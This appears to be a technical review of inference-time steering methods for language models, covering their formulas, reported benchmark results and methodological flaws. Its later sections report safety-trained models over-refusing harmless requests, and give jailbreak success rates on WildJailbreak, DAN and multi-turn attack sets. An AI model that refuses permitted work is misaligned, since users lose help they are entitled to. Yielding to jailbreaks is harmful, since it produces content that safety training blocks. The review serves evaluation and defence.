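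Another warning sign is that a few samples carry most of the weight. Suppose a batch of 1,000 answers in the maths example contains 200 correct answers and one mis-scored answer. With exponential weights and β = 0.1, the mis-scored answer has 99 per cent of the weight, and the effective sample size is about 1. A rare excellent answer would produce the same weights, so someone has to read the responses with the largest weights. This sign isn't visible in best-of-N, which always returns a single response, but a large gap between the highest score and the rest is a similar reason to check.

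Shrinking diversity can reveal an error that isn't obvious from any single response. If the selected responses to many different prompts become longer or share a phrase or an unusual format, the energy may be rewarding that feature instead of quality. Some loss of diversity is normal even with a correct energy, because excluding bad responses leaves fewer to choose from. The loss is more worrying when quality, measured independently of the energy, has stopped improving, or when the shared feature has nothing to do with the developer's goal.

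## Measured results on preferences and safety

### What a fair test measures

A learned score can rise while true quality falls, so a test of steering needs measures independent of the energy. It should also measure the added computation and any side effects.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted behaviour | Human judges, an independent model or an automatic check | Whether the steering works |
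| Fluency | Perplexity under a different model, or human ratings | Text that scores well but reads badly |
| Other abilities | Accuracy on unrelated tasks | Lost knowledge or skills |
| Diversity | Differences between several responses to one prompt | Collapse onto a few responses |
| Distance from the base | KL divergence | A larger change than the goal requires |
| Time per response | Seconds, or tokens generated | Gains that come from extra computation |

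For a reweighted base model, the distance follows directly from the formula for P*:

KL(P*‖P) = −(average energy under P*) − log Z

In the two-token example, this gives −0.435 + 0.994, the same 0.56 nats as before.

Steering should also outperform alternatives that use less compute. An instruction in the prompt adds almost none. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, takes a lot of compute once, while steering adds compute to every response. If a sampler takes 20 times as long as the base model, the natural control is best-of-20, which draws 20 responses from the base model and keeps the one that scores highest on the same reward.

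Many recent tests use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares a system's answers to 805 questions with answers from a version of GPT-4. The win rate is the share of comparisons the system wins, and a length-controlled version corrects for the advantage of long answers. Win rates from small tests are imprecise. For example, a win rate of 60 per cent on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

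### A small aligner beside a large frozen model

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a complete steering system called the Residual Alignment Model. A large frozen model, the proposer, suggests tokens, and a small trained language model, the aligner, chooses among them. If Q(x) is the aligner's probability for a response x, the target is

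P*(x) = P(x) Q(x) / Z

so the energy is −log Q(x). Training adjusts only the aligner, to minimise

−(average of log Q over wanted responses) + α · (average of log Q over the proposer's responses)

The first term trains the aligner to imitate the desired responses, and the second trains it to avoid what the proposer already generates. With preference data, rejected responses replace the proposer's. Varying α between 0.00001 and 0.1 made little difference. With α that small, training is close to plain imitation, so Q approaches the desired distribution D. For the product of P and Q to match D, Q would have to be proportional to D/P instead.

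At each step of generation, the program

1. draws several candidate tokens from the proposer with top-p sampling,
2. computes the aligner's probability for each candidate, and
3. rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws a token.

The user sees the first token almost immediately, because the system does not have to finish a response before scoring it. Normalising each step separately does not in general give the whole-response target exactly, although the paper's Proposition 2.1 states that it does. The proof replaces a sum of products with a product of sums, which is valid only if the normalising sum at each step does not depend on the preceding tokens. An aligner would miss the target in the same way if it had the probabilities of the autoregressive reward model in the earlier example, which opens with A or B equally often and then writes B ten times as often as A. The system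 is therefore a form of local reweighting. The implementation records which tokens the proposer drew but not how often, so the base probabilities affect the list of candidates but not the choice among them.

A fallback limits the aligner further. If the KL divergence from the proposer's next-token distribution to the aligner's exceeds 0.1 nats, the program draws the token from the proposer alone. The researchers treat a large difference as a sign that the small model has degraded. But at a divergence of 0.1, the two models' probabilities for any set of tokens differ by at most 22 percentage points, so the fallback also blocks strong preferences. In the example above, the divergence at the second token is 1.84 after A and 0.55 after B, so the program would ignore the aligner both times and produce the base model's output. The researchers do not report how often the program used the fallback.

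The proposer and the aligner must share a vocabulary. The researchers paired Llama-3.1-8B with an aligner listed in the results as having one billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-14B with one of three billion. Before freezing the proposers, the researchers fine-tuned them on a few thousand examples so that the models would end their responses properly. The table shows length-controlled win rates, in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. The instruction test is AlpacaEval 2, and the summary test compares 300 summaries of forum posts with reference summaries.

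| System | Llama, instructions | Llama, summaries | Qwen, instructions | Qwen, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 7.7 | 65.7 | 12.5 | 59.8 |
| Small model alone, fine-tuned | 1.4 | 39.3 | 11.7 | 57.0 |
| Proposer, with a small model rewriting its answers | 2.5 | 47.7 | 12.8 | 58.2 |
| Proposer with residual aligner | 8.3 | 70.2 | 15.4 | 61.9 |
| Proposer, fully fine-tuned | 8.6 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 66.9 |
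| Fully fine-tuned proposer with residual aligner | 10.6 | 71.8 | 17.9 | 71.6 |

With Llama, the aligner nearly matched full fine-tuning. With Qwen, it closed a little over half of the gap on instructions and less than a third on summaries.

A third task used Anthropic-HH, a set of human preferences between dialogue responses, and the proposer was first fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Adding the aligner raised Llama's win rate for helpfulness from 58.6 to 61.1 per cent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the whole model on preference pairs, reached 68.0. Adding the aligner to the DPO model raised its harmlessness from 73.1 to 79.9 per cent with GPT-4 as the judge, but only from 78.4 to 79.2 with Qwen2.5-72B. The aligner improved every reported score, though several of the gains are no larger than the sampling error of a 300-prompt test.

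The researchers calculate that training the one-billion-parameter aligner takes a quarter as much computation as fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter proposer. They report a 13.3-fold saving over DPO, but their own counts of 8 and 0.75 units give 10.7. Neither figure includes the preliminary fine-tuning or the generation of the proposer's examples. The evaluation has no prompting baseline and does not measure time per response, diversity, distance from the base model or loss of other abilities.

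### Steering a pretrained model into answering

A model that has only been pretrained often continues a question as if it were part of a web page, instead of answering it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, test whether a reward can correct this without changing any parameters. Their method, Energy-Based Decoding, is a form of Markov-chain editing, and the main results use a small reward model with 0.6 billion parameters. The program

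1. draws four responses, scores them and starts from the best,
2. divides the current response into 12 blocks, picks a boundary at random and has the base model rewrite everything after it, and
3. accepts the rewrite with probability min(1, exp(3.5(S′ − S))), where S and S′ are the old and new rewards, measured in standard deviations of the first four.

The program repeats steps 2 and 3 twelve times. When the base model proposes an entirely new response, its probabilities cancel from the acceptance rule. They also cancel here, but only if the program is equally likely to pick the same cut before and after the rewrite. This condition generally fails because a rewrite that changes the response's length moves the block boundaries, so the chain does not preserve the target distribution exactly. Even if the condition held, the method would be closer to a search than to exact sampling, because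 it takes only 12 steps from a hand-picked start.

The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0. Power sampling is the sampler by Karan and Du that uses no reward.

| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Energy-Based Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.8 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 14.6 | 12.7 | 28.2 |

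The rise from 8.8 to 44.5 is the largest of the five. Wang and colleagues call these figures the benchmark's standard score and do not name the judge when describing the metrics. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the method raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy from 69.0 to 79.2 per cent, matching power sampling.

Part of the gain comes from getting the model to answer in the requested form. On the mathematics problems, the share of Llama-3-8B's outputs with a marked final answer rose from 3.2 to 28.5 per cent, while accuracy rose only from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent. A few worked examples in the prompt might have a similar effect, but the experiments did not include that comparison.

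The Energy-Based Decoding experiments also had no best-of-N control. This control matters because the highest accuracy in the search over settings, 81.4 per cent, came from 25 candidates, the largest number tried. With Qwen3-8B-Base, Energy-Based Decoding took 415 seconds per open-ended question, compared with 21 for ordinary sampling and 894 for power sampling, so best-of-N could have drawn nearly 20 responses in the same time.

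Wang and colleagues report that steering closed much, and sometimes all, of the gap between the base models and their post-trained versions, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions. They show this comparison only in a chart of relative scores. The steered models still seem to behave quite differently from the post-trained ones. Across five pairs of models, steering raised the correlation between which questions the base model and its post-trained version answered correctly from 0.256 to only 0.385.

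Steering also worked better after some fine-tuning. It raised the mathematics accuracy of the original Llama-3.1-8B from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent, and that of a version fine-tuned on 10,000 selected examples from 4.6 to 15.0 per cent. This would be expected if the original model seldom wrote a correct solution for the reward to pick out.

### Choosing the balance between helpfulness and harm

To keep average harm within a limit τ, Chittepu and colleagues subtract a penalty λ times a separate harm score c(x) from the reward. Their method, LARA, finds the λ, zero or above, that minimises

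g(λ) = β · (average of log Z over prompts) + λτ

where Z is the normalising constant for the energy −(r(x) − λc(x))/β. The slope of g is τ minus the average harm under the target. Its curvature is the average variance of the harm score divided by β, which is never negative. Raising λ therefore never increases average harm, and a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. It needs only one set of responses from the base model, which it reweights for each trial value. In the two-token example, suppose that responses ending in A have a harm of 1, all others have a harm of 0, all rewards are equal and β is 1. A limit of 20 per cent then gives λ = 2.23.

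The guarantee concerns the error in λ. If the program uses N prompts and K responses to each, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|estimated λ − correct λ| ≤ ε/μ

where μ is the smallest curvature of g over the search interval. Apart from a logarithmic factor, ε is the sum of terms that shrink as 1/√N, 1/N and 1/√K. The scores must be bounded, and the correct λ must lie inside the interval, far enough from its ends. The constants can be enormous. If the limits on the two scores, the largest permitted λ and β all equal 1, bringing the K term down to 0.1 takes about 240 million responses per prompt. The theorem therefore shows that the estimate converges, but it is no practical guide to sample size.

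Even a perfect λ limits only the average harm, so rare, severe failures can still occur. The limit also depends on users' prompts resembling the calibration prompts. The calculation applies to the exact target distribution, which best-of-N does not sample from.

The calibrated penalty nevertheless worked well with best-of-N in tests on two three-billion-parameter models. With smaller penalties, responses exceeded the harm limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Chittepu and colleagues also compared methods on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the preferences used to train the reward and harm models. For the Llama model, calibrated best-of-N scored higher on helpfulness than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about the same on harmlessness, as measured by separate reward and harm models. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under a similar harm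 limit, had the best balance overall. The token-level methods were more harmless than the starting model but less helpful.

GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-N barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, which suggests that it was rating overall quality. The scoring models may also share the biases of the models that selected the responses, and so show improvements that do not appear in an independent judge's ratings.

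### Toxicity and style, one token at a time

GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, is one of two methods from 2021 that established the token-level approach to reducing toxicity. It trains a second language model to write in either a wanted or an unwanted class, such as non-toxic or toxic. At each step, it compares the text's probability under the two classes and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that each candidate token belongs to the wanted class. It uses these estimates to reweight the base model's probabilities and filter out poor candidates.

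DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, adds two models, an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text. It multiplies each token's base probability by the expert's probability divided by the anti-expert's. Suppose the next word is either an insult or a neutral word, and the base model gives the insult a probability of 10 per cent, the expert 1 per cent and the anti-expert 20 per cent. After the two results are rescaled to sum to 1, the insult's probability is about 0.4 per cent. Both methods must run additional models at every step.

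*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces these models with a table of word statistics. Its method, SWAI, counts how often each token occurs in text of the wanted class and in all other classes. The token's score is the difference in log-odds divided by its standard error, which keeps rare words from getting extreme scores. During generation, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits (the unnormalised outputs) of the 50 with the highest table scores. This is an energy of −1.5 on the favoured tokens, which multiplies their odds by about 4.5 at each step.

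The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o judging whether each text matched one of three requested levels of reading difficulty or politeness.

| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Reading level, perplexity | Politeness, accuracy | Politeness, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
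| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

On reading level, the other methods did little better than guessing. On politeness, SWAI was the most accurate, but its text was less predictable than text from prompting or DExperts, a sign of lower fluency. Prompting was a weak baseline because the model had no instruction tuning. Three human readers correctly identified the reading level of 78, 63 and 73 per cent of elementary, intermediate and advanced texts respectively, less often than GPT-4o did.

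An and colleagues also showed that the gains depend on the word statistics. Shuffling the scores among tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the table for advanced text when the target was elementary text cut accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent. Accuracy also fell when the strength of the added amount was below or above 1.5.

The toxicity results are harder to interpret because the test measured whether each text matched the requested class, which was sometimes toxic. SWAI had an accuracy of 78.3 per cent, compared with 76.9 for DExperts, 52.6 for GeDi and 50.3 for prompting. DExperts had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.585 compared with 0.552 for SWAI. These figures measure steering in both directions, so they do not show how much a developer could reduce toxicity by steering only away from it.

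### An energy that moves hidden states

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as how to treat a burn. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, address this with Energy Landscape Steering. Its learned energy scores the network's hidden state h at a given layer instead of a text. During generation, the program moves the hidden state towards lower energy:

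h′ = h − η∇E(h)

where ∇E(h) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. The rest of the network then computes the next token from h′.

The parameters stay frozen, as in reweighting, but the energy does not multiply any output probability by a known factor. For example, an energy difference of 2.30 between two hidden states does not mean a tenfold change in any odds. Developers therefore have no target distribution over responses to check the samples against, so they have to measure the method's effect.

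To train the energy function, Jiang and colleagues collected the model's responses to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from a medical safety dataset. They used hidden states from helpful answers and justified refusals as good examples, and hidden states from false refusals and harmful answers as bad examples. The training formula has the same form as the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation.

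The table shows the percentage of prompts the model answered before and after steering. OR-Bench Hard contains harmless prompts that models often refuse, so a higher percentage is better. JailbreakBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests, so a lower percentage is better.

| Model | OR-Bench Hard | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 14.8 → 78.4 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 1.6 → 2.5 |
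| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.3 → 82.6 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 10.7 → 9.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5 → 97.2 | 49.0 → 43.0 | 61.5 → 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 → 80.6 | 12.0 → 11.0 | 28.3 → 23.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1 → 84.8 | 14.0 → 10.0 | 20.1 → 18.9 |

The two Llama models refused far fewer harmless prompts and answered harmful ones about as often as before. Accuracy on general knowledge questions stayed the same for all five models. For Llama-3.1, the average time per prompt rose from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds. A competing method, AdaSteer, did almost as well on harmless prompts, at 81.1 per cent, but raised the share of HarmBench requests that Llama-3.1 answered from 10.7 to 13.5 per cent.

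The safety figures are imprecise because JailbreakBench has only 100 prompts, so a rate of 10 per cent has a standard error of 3 points. The program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", both when labelling the training data and when scoring these tests. It counted any response without such a phrase as an answer, even if the response was useless, so some of the improvement could be a change in wording.

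Steering also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On Llama-3.1, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.5 to 20.7 per cent on the WildJailbreak set and from 53.3 to 37.2 per cent on the DAN set. The best fine-tuning method did slightly worse on these sets, at 24.0 and 39.6 per cent, but better on a third, WildGuardTest, at 13.8 per cent compared with 21.9 for steering. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on general knowledge by five to six points. In a test of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, steering cut the success rate from 76 to 32 per cent, though the test covered only 50 harmful goals.

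### Long outputs, unfamiliar prompts and adversarial users

| Method | Long outputs | Unfamiliar prompts | Adversarial users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Alignment Model | No separate test | General instructions only | No jailbreaks |
| Energy-Based Decoding | Open-ended writing, up to 3,072 tokens | Six benchmarks with the same settings | Not tested |
| LARA | No separate test | Not tested | Harmful requests, but no jailbreaks |
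| SWAI | No separate test | Not tested | Prompts from a toxicity dataset, but no jailbreaks |
| Energy Landscape Steering | No separate test | Trained on medical prompts, tested on general ones | Jailbreaks in one or several turns |

None of these evaluations reports how results change with response length, although errors from local reweighting can accumulate from token to token. Jiang and colleagues leave models that write long chains of reasoning for future work.

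Of the five methods, only Energy Landscape Steering was tested against jailbreaks, and it does not reweight outputs. With it, Llama-3.1 answered 9.4 per cent of HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests and 28.9 per cent of the adversarial versions. The other four methods' failure rates under attack are unknown, and a prompt that makes a harmful response more likely from the base model can also make it more likely after steering.
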